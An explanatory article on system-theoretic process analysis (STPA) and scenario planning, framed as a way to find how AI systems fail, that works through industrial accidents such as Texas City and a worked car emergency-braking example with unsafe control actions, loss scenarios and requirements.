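# Scenario planning and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for identifying how AI systems fail

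## How can a system fail when every part works as designed?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst models the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then asks how each command could become unsafe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method in the early 2000s, and engineers now use it mainly in aviation, defence and the car industry. In scenario planning, which comes from strategy and policy work, planners describe several plausible futures and test a plan against each. Researchers have begun to apply both methods to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model in use is one part of a larger system that includes the software around it, the people who operate or supervise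 it, the company that deploys it and the authorities that regulate the company. Harm can start in any of these parts or in the way they interact.

An accident at a chemical works in England shows how harm can come from the interaction between parts. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) takes the case from Trevor Kletz, an expert on chemical plant safety. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried the heat away. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did what its requirements specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling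 water, which therefore stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the air.

According to Leveson, no component failed in this accident. A more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. This was an interaction failure, a hazard that arises even though each part works as specified. Leveson calls it a "system accident", an older term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. The remedy was a rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Nobody could have found that rule by inspecting either valve alone, because it concerns the order in which they open.

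Leveson and Thomas (2018) give more examples in their handbook for users of STPA. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, when the software had to shut off the descent engines. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software interpreted these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars.

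One can fairly reply that the specification failed in each case. Leveson and Thomas would probably agree, since they trace these accidents to flaws in system engineering. Testing a part against its specification cannot expose an error in the specification itself.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

In STPA, a loss is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable. Besides death and injury, Leveson and Thomas list pollution, a failed mission, damage to a reputation and a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. STPA defines the two separately because engineers control only some of the factors that determine whether a loss occurs. At a nuclear power plant, they can control whether radioactive material gets out, but not the wind and perhaps not the location of the nearest city. The release is therefore the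 hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. A release is still a hazard if the wind carries it harmlessly out to sea.

A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to avoid a hazard. Analysts usually write one by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". A further constraint can cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. In this example, the system must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision.

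A sociotechnical system is the machines, people, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome. A failure pathway is a causal route from conditions in a system and its surroundings to a loss. It may include a broken pump, a wrong requirement, a tired operator or a budget.

Safety differs from reliability. An engineer can establish how reliably a valve meets its specification by studying the valve alone, but must know what plant it is in to judge whether it is safe. Leveson points out that a component that is perfectly safe in one system may not be safe in another. She therefore treats safety as an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that appears only when the parts interact.

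### What the older methods trace

Three techniques dominated hazard analysis before STPA, and all remain in use. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a tank explosion, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure forwards to its effects. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the usual method in the process industries, traces deviations rather than failures. A team goes through the design and asks, for instance, what would happen if a pipe that should carry a flow had none.

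According to Leveson and Thomas, all these methods depend on taking the system apart. That works if the components behave the same alone as together, if no feedback loops or other indirect effects connect them, and if the analyst can examine interactions two at a time. These assumptions held well enough for electromechanical machines but fit software badly. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a program does the same thing every time and causes trouble when that thing is wrong for the circumstances. Leveson has seen many fault trees with a box labelled "Software Fails", which gives the reader no idea what the software might do.

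An FMEA of the English reactor would cover the computer stopping, the water valve sticking or the oil sensor failing. It would have no obvious place for a computer that follows its instructions at the wrong moment. A HAZOP team would probably do better, because it considers deviations such as too little cooling water, but it would still have to notice that a correct response to a gearbox warning could cause the shortage. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson grants that HAZOP is very powerful and has served the process industry well for 60 years, but objects that it and its contemporaries date from before computers ran the plant. These criticisms come from the people who built the rival method, and only side-by-side trials can settle how much the older techniques miss in practice.

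Another weakness of explaining an accident as a chain of events is that someone must choose which event counts as the cause. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight management computer. R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for why the pilot typed R after asking for Rozo. They range from the captain skipping the usual check with his co-pilot, through a chart and a computer that used different codes, to the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator who wants someone to blame will stop at the pilot, and the charts won't be corrected.

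### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, losses occur because controls fail to keep a system within its safety constraints. This can happen when a component breaks, a requirement is missing, or nobody enforces a rule.

The model's basic unit is the feedback loop. A controller, human or machine, issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state through sensors, displays or reports. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's state. In software, the process model is just the values of some stored variables. A thermostat needs one or two of these, while air traffic control needs a great many. A human controller's process model is usually called a mental model. Leveson takes the conditions for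 control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, contain a model of it and be able to find out its state.

An operator monitoring the pressure in a vessel opens a vent when the gauge rises. If the gauge sticks while the pressure rises, she leaves the vent shut, which is the right decision given the reading she sees. A false process model can thus make a competent controller dangerous. The model may be wrong from the start, through poor training or a programming error, or become wrong later because feedback is missing, false or late. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, an indicator showed only that a valve had received its command, and operators took it to mean that the valve had moved. A person who supervises an automated controller needs two models, one of the physical process and one of the automation. Leveson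 cites surveys in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their automation worked.

Control loops also form a hierarchy. The operator who controls a machine is the controlled process in her manager's loop. The manager answers to the company's executives, who answer to a regulator, which answers to a legislature. Laws, standards, budgets and work instructions travel down this control structure, while audits, incident reports and complaints travel up. An arrow on the diagram means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that commands will be obeyed or that feedback will arrive.

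Leveson draws two of these stacks side by side, one for a system's development and one for its operation, because the people who run a system need to know what its designers assumed. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) gives the example of pacemakers, whose designers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began using the same device in children, the original hazard analysis no longer held. Standards can also take years to write, so when technology changes quickly, the lower levels may have to adapt or add to the controls they receive.

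STAMP measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas conventional practice multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity. Analysts using STAMP don't have to invent a failure rate for software, but they also don't get a single figure that a regulator could compare with a target.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The official account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). A crew restarting a processing unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The written procedure called for a partly open outlet valve, but the operator at the control board had closed it because he believed those were his instructions.

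The tower's level transmitter covered only the bottom few feet, and someone had calibrated it wrongly, so its reading fell as the liquid rose. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, and a separate high-level alarm that should have warned him did not sound. The tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. The flows into and out of the unit appeared on different screens, so he could not see the imbalance in one place. By 1:20 p.m. the liquid had overflowed through the relief system, spouted from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

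The operator based his control actions on a false process model. The CSB's findings about the people and organizations above him fit the same control loop.

| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback | How control fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board operator | Flow into and out of the tower | A falling level reading and a silent alarm | Kept the outlet valve shut while the tower filled |
| Refinery managers | Staffing, training, maintenance | High liquid levels at most earlier start-ups, which they did not investigate; some staff feared retaliation for reporting problems | Left one board operator in charge of three units; cut the central training staff from 28 to eight |
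| BP executives and board | Budgets and oversight | A low rate of personal injuries | Set targets for budget cuts of 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator | Inspections and citations | Injury rates, which guided its choice of sites | Gave no priority to planned process safety inspections there; in the 1990s withdrew a citation against a similar vent stack |

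BP's executives and OSHA both relied on the injury rate to judge safety. That rate mostly reflects slips, trips and falls, so it can stay low even when a plant is close to exploding. Like the operator who relied on the transmitter, they were misled by a reassuring number that did not track the danger.

Several instruments at Texas City were faulty, so the accident was not purely an interaction failure. Analysts using STAMP handle such faults by asking why the controls allowed them. Staff had reported the bad level indicator and the dirty sight glass before the start-up, but it went ahead. Leveson attributes most of the component failures there to inadequate maintenance procedures. The CSB also identified the management causes, but without STAMP. Its investigators used a timeline and a logic tree, and modelled their inquiry on the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had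 given organisational culture as much weight as the immediate cause. A thorough inquiry can evidently trace causes up the control structure without STAMP once a disaster has drawn attention to it. STAMP's larger promise is that analysts can examine each of these control loops before an accident.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) notes that BP had never assessed how its budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganisations would affect safety. The board concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had done so, and it asked OSHA to make such reviews compulsory. That request was the only one of the investigation's 26 recommendations still open after twenty years.

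Leveson also used STAMP to build CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a companion method for analyzing past accidents. She has applied it to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which comes closer to a pure interaction failure. As operators warmed up a reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene, an automatic system closed a line to keep liquid out of the flare, the chimney that burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but closing the line also trapped the gas that was building up behind it. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought the start-up was going too slowly. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody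 had repeated the tests.

### From accident model to method, and two kinds of scenario

The accident model appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in April 2004. By that December, Leveson had released a working paper on STPA, which then stood for "STAMP-based Analysis". She tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and on Ontario's public water supply, so from the start the method covered institutions as well as machines. She published the book *Engineering a Safer World* in 2012 and, with John Thomas, the handbook in 2018. In the handbook's procedure, analysts define losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions (commands that lead to a hazard in a stated context), and then develop what the handbook calls scenarios.

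The word "scenario" means different things in STPA and scenario planning. In STPA, a loss scenario describes how causes within the modelled system lead to an unsafe control action or stop a safe one from working. At Texas City, one loss scenario would be that the board operator keeps the outlet valve shut because the level reading falls while the tower fills. In scenario planning, a scenario describes one plausible future around the system, so that planners can consider what conditions the system may have to work in and whether present plans would still work under them.

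If planners had studied the same refinery in 1999, when BP took it over through a merger, one of their scenarios might have described a company that twice cuts its budget by a quarter while maintenance falls behind and the training department loses its staff. That scenario would have given a safety analyst reason to doubt that the level transmitter, the alarm and the sight glass would all still be working in 2005, although it would not have mentioned specific valves or commands, or explained the explosion by itself.

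## How is an STPA carried out?

Engineers use STPA on systems that have not failed, and often on systems that nobody has built yet, to look for causes like those of the Texas City explosion. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an early tutorial on the method, describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens".

An STPA has four steps. Analysts first define the losses, hazards and safety constraints, then model the control structure, then identify unsafe control actions (UCAs), and finally identify loss scenarios. They usually go through the steps more than once, because a later step often exposes a gap in an earlier one.

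Leveson and Thomas demonstrate the steps using an airliner's wheel brakes. Automatic emergency braking in a car is a simpler example. The figures are round numbers and don't describe any real car.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road towards a stationary obstacle. Its forward sensor detects the obstacle at 50 m. The software waits 1.0 s to confirm that the obstacle is real and then commands the brakes, which take 0.5 s to respond and then slow the car at 8 m/s². The car covers 30 m in those 1.5 s and then needs another v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 m to stop. It therefore needs 55 m in total but has only 50 m. It is 20 m from the obstacle when the brakes take effect, and it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 20), or about 8.9 m/s.

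Suppose the specifications require a sensor range of 50 m, a 1.0 s wait in the software, and the same brake response and deceleration that occurred in the crash. Then every part met its specification, so the crash was an interaction failure, and a more reliable brake would not have prevented it.

### Deciding what to prevent

Analysts begin by asking the stakeholders what they value, and they restate each answer as a loss. Drivers, other road users and the manufacturer might agree on two:

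- L-1: Death or injury of people in or near the car
- L-2: Damage to the car or other property

Leveson and Thomas set three tests for a hazard. It must describe a state of the whole system, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and it must be a state that the designers never want. "Brake failure" does not pass, because it names a component and a possible cause. A team that wrote it down as a hazard would go looking for faults in the brakes and might never add up the 55 metres. "Aircraft in flight" does not pass either, since nobody would build an aircraft that had to avoid flying. The word "unsafe" should not appear in a hazard at all, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Two are enough for the illustration:

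- H-1: The car is closer to an object in its path than its braking distance [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The car slows more sharply than the traffic behind it can match [L-1, L-2]

The brackets record which losses each hazard can lead to. Inverting the hazards gives the first two safety constraints, and a third covers what must happen if the car gets too close anyway:

- SC-1: The car must stay at least its braking distance from any object in its path [H-1]
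- SC-2: The car must not slow more sharply than the traffic behind it can match [H-2]
- SC-3: If the car comes closer to an object than its braking distance, it must lose as much speed as possible before impact [H-1]

The car in the illustration violates SC-1 but partly satisfies SC-3, because hitting the obstacle at 8.9 m/s instead of 20 m/s reduces the crash energy by 80 per cent.

None of the constraints mentions a radar, a camera or a confirmation time. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who specify a solution this early may overlook better ones. At 20 m/s, the designers could satisfy SC-1 with a sensor range of 55 m, a wait of 0.75 s or brakes that respond in 0.25 s. A deceleration of 10 m/s² would also work, though ordinary tyres would struggle to provide it. If three suppliers make the sensor, the software and the brakes, each can reasonably leave the missing five metres to the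 others. SC-1 applies to the whole car, so whoever is responsible for the car has to make up the shortfall.

### Drawing the control structure

In the car's control structure diagram, the emergency braking controller is above the brakes. The driver is above the controller and can switch it off, but can also brake and steer directly. Higher up, the manufacturer sets the confirmation time through the software and receives crash reports and complaints. An approval authority is above the manufacturer.

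The diagram shows functions rather than wiring. Its arrows carry labels such as "Brake" or "wheel speed". Leveson and Thomas advise against labels such as "encoded digital packets", which don't describe what the message does. They also begin with broad elements. For example, "flight crew" can stand for two or three pilots until the analyst has a reason to separate them.

It isn't always obvious who controls whom, because influence alone is not control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic controllers respond, but she has no authority over them, so her message counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control actions with feedback usually does little harm. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will skip it when identifying UCAs, but when searching for loss scenarios will still consider what happens if the message is late or missing.

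Once the controllers are on the page, the analysts give each one responsibilities. They then ask what its process model must contain for it to carry them out, and what feedback would keep that model accurate. On the airliner, the brake control unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid. It must therefore be able to tell that the aircraft is skidding, and for that it needs the wheel speeds. The same reasoning for the car's emergency braking controller gives this table:

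| Responsibility | What the process model must contain | Feedback in the present design |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in time for an object ahead [SC-1] | Distance to the object and speed of approach | Forward sensor, wheel speeds |
| Allow for the state of the road [SC-1] | Tyre grip, and so the braking distance | None: the software assumes 8 m/s² |
| Avoid braking too sharply for the traffic behind [SC-2] | Distance to the vehicle behind | None |
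| Release the brakes once the danger has passed [SC-2] | Whether the path is clear | Forward sensor |

Two of the four rows have no feedback, which the analysts can see before they consider any unsafe commands. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can reveal flaws like this. It may also show feedback going to someone who can't act on it, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component. In the car, for example, the driver may be pressing the accelerator when the software commands the brakes, so the designers have to decide which command takes precedence.

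A team can start with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and add detail as the design develops. Leveson and Thomas urge teams to start early, citing a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. The estimate is old, but the illustration shows why starting early helps. The team can add a longer-range sensor at the concept stage by changing a line in the specification, but would have to recall the cars to add it once they are on the road.

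### Finding the unsafe control actions

The analysts next take each control action in turn and ask how it could lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways:

1. The controller does not provide it.
2. The controller provides it.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or holds it too long.

For the car's Brake command, the four questions yield at least six UCAs:

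| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The controller does not provide Brake when an object is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | H-1 |
| Provided | UCA-2: The controller provides Brake when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind | H-2 |
| Provided | UCA-3: The controller provides Brake with too little force when an object is in the car's path | H-1 |
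| Wrong time | UCA-4: The controller provides Brake more than 0.75 s after a stationary object comes within 50 m, when the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-5: The controller stops providing Brake while the car is still moving towards the object | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-6: The controller goes on providing Brake after the path has cleared, when another vehicle is close behind | H-2 |

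The limit in UCA-4 comes from the braking distance. The brakes must engage while the car is still 25 m from the obstacle, so the car can travel only 25 m after detection, which takes 1.25 s. The brakes take 0.5 s of that to respond, which leaves 0.75 s for the software. Early in a project the team may not know such a figure, in which case Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) in its place.

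Every well-formed UCA has five parts. In UCA-2, these are the controller (the emergency braking controller), the type (provides), the control action (Brake), the context (the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind) and the linked hazard (H-2). The context matters most, because if a command were dangerous in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design.

The context should state what is actually true on the road, but beginners often give an outcome or a cause instead. "The controller provides Brake, resulting in a collision" gives the outcome and leaves out the circumstances, so nobody can turn it into a rule for the software. "The controller provides Brake when its process model wrongly contains an obstacle" gives one cause. Causes belong in the last step, where the analysts try to find all the different errors that could lead the controller to brake on a clear road.

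Leveson and Thomas would keep UCA-4 on the list even though the driver might brake, because STPA is a worst-case method and the driver may be looking elsewhere. No one would deliberately design the controller to brake late just because the driver might be paying attention. The drawback of this policy is that the list grows long and doesn't show how likely each UCA is. A team can rank UCAs by the severity of the losses they could lead to, but it needs other evidence to know which will occur often.

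STPA analyzes people's commands in the same way as software's. The driver's command to switch off emergency braking is unsafe if she gives it before joining heavy traffic. On the airliner, it is unsafe for the crew to leave the brake control unit on when the brakes are behaving abnormally, or to switch it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs the unit's anti-skid function.

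Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The claim is plausible, because a controller either provides a command or does not, and any command it provides has a time and perhaps a duration. A command with the wrong strength or direction counts as a variant of the second type, as in UCA-3. But the proof covers only the types, so analysts may still miss contexts in which braking could be dangerous.

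Inverting a UCA gives a constraint on the controller. UCA-4 becomes "The controller must provide Brake within 0.75 s of a stationary object coming within 50 m, when the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road." The programmers now have a time limit to meet, but they don't yet know what might cause the software to exceed it.

### Why the brakes come on too late

Loss scenarios fall into two classes: those that explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, and those that explain why a correct command might not take effect.

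To build the first class, analysts start from a UCA and work backwards. The controller may have broken down or lost power. It may have received an unsafe instruction from another controller. Its control algorithm, meaning the rules by which it chooses commands, may be wrong. Or its process model may not match reality, in which case the analysts have to explain how the mismatch arose. For UCA-4, this search might produce three scenarios:

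- LS-1: The software waits 1.0 s at every speed, as its specification requires. The engineers chose that figure for a car travelling at 15 m/s, which needs about 37 m to stop. The manufacturer later approved the system for faster roads, and nobody recalculated the wait.
- LS-2: The sensor loses the obstacle for a moment 0.6 s after first detecting it, and the software starts its count again. The Brake command goes out after 1.6 s, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16.5 m/s.
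- LS-3: Dirt on the sensor cuts its range to 35 m. The car covers 10 m while the brakes respond and needs another 25 m to stop, so the software has no time left to confirm anything.

In LS-1, the algorithm is at fault. In LS-2, the sensor's feedback is incomplete and the software misinterprets it. In LS-3, the feedback arrives too late to be useful.

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts trace a feedback problem to its source. In one of their scenarios, an airliner's automatic brakes stay off after landing because the controller's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne. To complete the explanation, analysts must ask why the touchdown signal did not arrive. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly for the sensors to register a landing. Software that filters the wheel-speed signal may delay it, or a crosswind landing may produce contradictory signals. Engineers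 can address each of these causes. In another scenario, no component fails, but the anti-skid system briefly lets the wheel speed drop to zero and the controller registers the aircraft as already stopped.

For the second class, the analysts assume that the controller has done its job. Suppose it provides Brake after 0.6 s, which is early enough for the car to stop with 3 m to spare:

- LS-4: The brakes do not respond because the anti-skid system is releasing them at that moment and its commands take priority.
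- LS-5: The brakes respond, but the road is wet and the car slows at only 5 m/s². It hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

To cover security as well, analysts need to add only one question at each point: could an adversary fake, alter or block this command or feedback? Someone who jammed the car's forward sensor could cause the same delay as the dirt in LS-3.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list factors separately, such as "sensor dirty", "road wet" and "processor slow". Such a list doesn't show how the factors combine, and it reduces the analysis to FMEA, which considers one failure at a time. A small loss of sensor range and a slightly damp road might together cause the crash when neither would alone.

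### Turning scenarios into requirements

The analysts can now write requirements that address the causes they have found.

| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| LS-1 | R-1: The controller must set its confirmation time according to the car's speed and, at 20 m/s on a dry road, must provide Brake within 0.6 s of detection |
| LS-2 | R-2: A gap in detection shorter than TBD seconds must not restart the confirmation count |
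| LS-3 | R-3: The controller must monitor the sensor's actual range and warn the driver when the car could not stop within it |
| LS-4 | R-4: The brake system must still reach a deceleration of at least 8 m/s² on a dry road when the anti-skid system is active |
| LS-5 | R-5: The controller must estimate tyre grip and use the estimate to calculate braking distance |

R-1 depends on the longest permissible wait, which is (R − v²/2a)/v − t, where R is the sensor's range, v the speed, a the deceleration and t the brakes' response time. At 15 m/s this is about 1.9 s, so the original setting of 1.0 s was reasonable for a slower car. At 20 m/s it is 0.75 s. At 25 m/s it is negative, so no change to the software can stop the car in time. The manufacturer would have to fit a better sensor or accept that, at this speed, the system can only make a crash less severe.

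R-5 has a similar limit. On the wet road in LS-5, the braking distance from 20 m/s is 40 m. The car has 10 m to spare, but it travels that far while the brakes respond. A good grip estimate cannot shorten the stopping distance, but it can trigger a warning to the driver before any obstacle appears.

These requirements specify behaviour, so a test engineer can check R-1 with a stopwatch and a dummy obstacle. Aviation engineers often write requirements as probabilities instead. Leveson and Thomas quote an industry standard under which the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off must occur fewer than five times in ten million flights. They argue that nobody can ensure such a figure when software controls the brakes.

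### When braking is the hazard

Shortening the confirmation time would help prevent UCA-4 but make UCA-2 more likely, so an engineer has to consider both when setting it. With less time to check, the software will more often mistake a metal plate or an overhead sign for an obstacle and brake on a clear road.

Suppose the car brakes needlessly at 8 m/s², with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes just as hard. When she starts braking, her car is closing on the one in front at 12 m/s, and she hits it about 2.4 s after it began to slow. In this example, the needless braking causes a harder collision than the late braking did.

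Similarly, the airliner's automatic system must apply the brakes promptly after touchdown, but the same command is dangerous during take-off. It is most dangerous just after the aircraft passes its decision speed, beyond which the crew can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway.

Preventing UCA-2 and preventing UCA-4 therefore require opposite changes to the confirmation time. STPA reveals this conflict but doesn't determine the best value. To choose one, engineers need test data on how often the sensor reports false obstacles after 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 s. They could also add a second source of evidence, such as a camera to check the radar's readings, so that a shorter wait causes fewer mistakes.

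### Tracing a requirement back to a loss

The labels and brackets link each requirement to the losses it is meant to prevent. R-1 exists because of LS-1, which explains UCA-4, which leads to H-1, which can cause L-1 and L-2. An engineer can follow these links from a loss to check that each hazard, UCA and scenario beneath it has led to some requirement, or from a requirement to find out why it is there.

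The trail is most useful when the design changes. Suo (2016), in *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA*, notes that carmakers keep adding features to old vehicle designs, and that the results are hard to keep safe without suitable techniques and tools. Suppose the manufacturer fits a sensor with a range of 70 m. The trail from R-1 leads to a calculation that assumed 50 m. With the new sensor, a wait of 1.0 s is acceptable again at 20 m/s, and the longer wait makes needless braking less likely. Without the trail, a later team would find an unexplained 0.6 s in the code and either never change it or change it without knowing why it was chosen.

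Analysts can use the same trail to find what to re-examine when the surroundings change. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a country with icy winters, they need to recheck every item that assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s². This works only if they wrote the assumption down, as they did in UCA-4 with the words "on a dry road".

### How many contexts are there?

An analyst who fills in the UCA table from experience may overlook a context. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas argues for a formal version of STPA because it gives newcomers more guidance, lets software tools do part of the work and check for completeness, and produces requirements precise enough for a computer to execute. The applications he lists include a radiation therapy machine and adaptive cruise control in cars.

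In the formal version, an unsafe control action consists of a source controller, a type, a control action and a context, written (SC, T, CA, Co), and it must link to a hazard. The type is either "provided" or "not provided". Timing goes into the context or into extra columns, so the analyst has to explain what "too early" means. For example, engineers can design for a rule that a space station's robotic arm must not capture a visiting spacecraft while the spacecraft's thrusters are on, but a rule that says only "too early" is of little help to them.

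A context assigns one value to each relevant variable, and analysts can identify these variables from the hazards. H-1 depends on whether an object is so near that braking must start now, and H-2 depends on whether another vehicle is too close behind. A context table lists every combination of values, and analysts judge for each one whether providing or withholding the command would cause a hazard.

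| Must braking start now? | Is a vehicle too close behind? | Hazard if the controller provides Brake | Hazard if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | None |
| No | Yes | H-2 | None |
| Yes | No | None | H-1 |
| Yes | Yes | H-2 | H-1 |

Two logical rules turn the table into requirements. Let HP be true in every context where providing the command causes a hazard, and HNP in every context where withholding it does. Let R be true wherever the requirements call for the command. Safe requirements must then satisfy:

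HP ⇒ not R

HNP ⇒ R

In the second row HP is true, so the controller must not brake. In the third row HNP is true, so it must brake. In the last row both are true, so no version of R satisfies both rules. A computer can find such a conflict, but people have to resolve it.

They might accept the lesser hazard. At 20 m/s, braking and risking a rear-end collision is probably better than hitting a real obstacle at full speed. A design change can sometimes remove the conflict. With a sensor range of 100 m and the original 1.0 s wait, the car could stop at a gentle 2.9 m/s², and the driver 20 m behind would have time to react.

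Conflicts like this also occur in real designs. A formal analysis of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor examined the command to close a valve on the main steam line. The context table had 16 rows, from four variables with two values each. In seven rows, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous, because a pipe or tube was leaking and the backup cooling was inadequate. Existing controllers did not account for the backup cooling and might close the valve after any rupture.

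The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Ten variables with two values each give 1,024 contexts, and twenty give more than a million. The analysts must consider each context twice, once for providing the command and once for withholding it, and repeat this for every other command.

Analysts can keep the tables small by using abstract conditions. Dividing speed, distance and tyre grip into ten steps each would give 1,000 combinations, so the braking table replaces them with one condition, whether braking must start now. The analysts can settle the high-level rules first and later define how the controller will determine this from its sensors. Similarly, a table for a train's automatic doors can have one column for "emergency", meaning any condition in which passengers must get out. Fire, smoke and toxic gas need separate treatment only when someone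 chooses the detectors.

Analysts can also merge many of the rows. When a train is moving, its doors should stay shut whatever the values of the other variables, so a single row can stand for eight contexts. For larger tables, the analysts write a few general rules and use a tool to fill in the rows. The tool can then report rows that no rule covers and rows where two rules conflict.

These shortcuts rely on values that cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" do not fully describe a train door, because it can also stick halfway. A tool also cannot add a variable that nobody has listed. If no one on the braking team considers that a car towing a heavy trailer needs more distance to stop, the software will calculate the wrong moment to brake, even though every row of the table looks correct.

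## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

An STPA can miss a hazard if nobody thinks of the right variable. Every other method misses hazards too, so engineers choosing a method want to know which one misses more. Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real system, so researchers have instead compared each method's findings with later accidents, a rival method's findings, or the judgement of experts.

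By these measures, STPA has repeatedly found serious hazards that competent teams using older methods had missed, mostly in software logic and in how people and automation interact. It is much less clear how often this happens, or which hazards STPA misses that the older methods find. STPA's developers and their colleagues at MIT also took part in most of the comparisons that explain in any detail how they were done.

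### The fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a study of a fertiliser plant to be the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far. Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas presented the study at a chemical engineering symposium in 2022. The system they studied removed carbon dioxide from the plant's process gas and was controlled partly by automation and partly by people.

Before the plant started up, a multidisciplinary team carried out a HAZOP on this system. Its facilitators had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. The team produced 436 actions, many of them about interlocks, alarms, procedures and deviations such as "no flow". But the team did not identify the requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. The lack of this requirement contributed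 to a later hydrogen fire at the plant.

A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. The team knew nothing about the fire and worked from general design information from before start-up. It had less than half the HAZOP team's members and time, and it knew less about the plant, though it could ask specific questions that came up during the analysis. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that followed it.

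Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked or broken valve. The HAZOP was weaker on missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, missing feedback, and possible conflicts between two controllers' commands. For example, a manual command might open a valve just as an automatic trip was shutting down the equipment downstream. The HAZOP also gave too little attention to assumptions about the operators. Operators who have learned to rely on an automatic trip will probably expect it to work even in the one case where it doesn't.

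Keeping both teams ignorant of the fire was a strength of the study, because hindsight makes a missed hazard look obvious. The choice of plant was a weakness. HAZOP had already missed the most important flaw there, so STPA could only match or beat HAZOP on that flaw. The result shows that STPA can find a hazard that a well-run HAZOP overlooked. To learn whether the reverse is equally common, researchers would also need HAZOP teams to analyze plants that had relied on STPA and then had accidents.

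The study covered one plant and used one team per method, so the difference in results could also be partly due to who was on each team. MIT's list of STPA publications describes the study as blind, but the blinding applied to the teams. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was one of the four people who compared the results.

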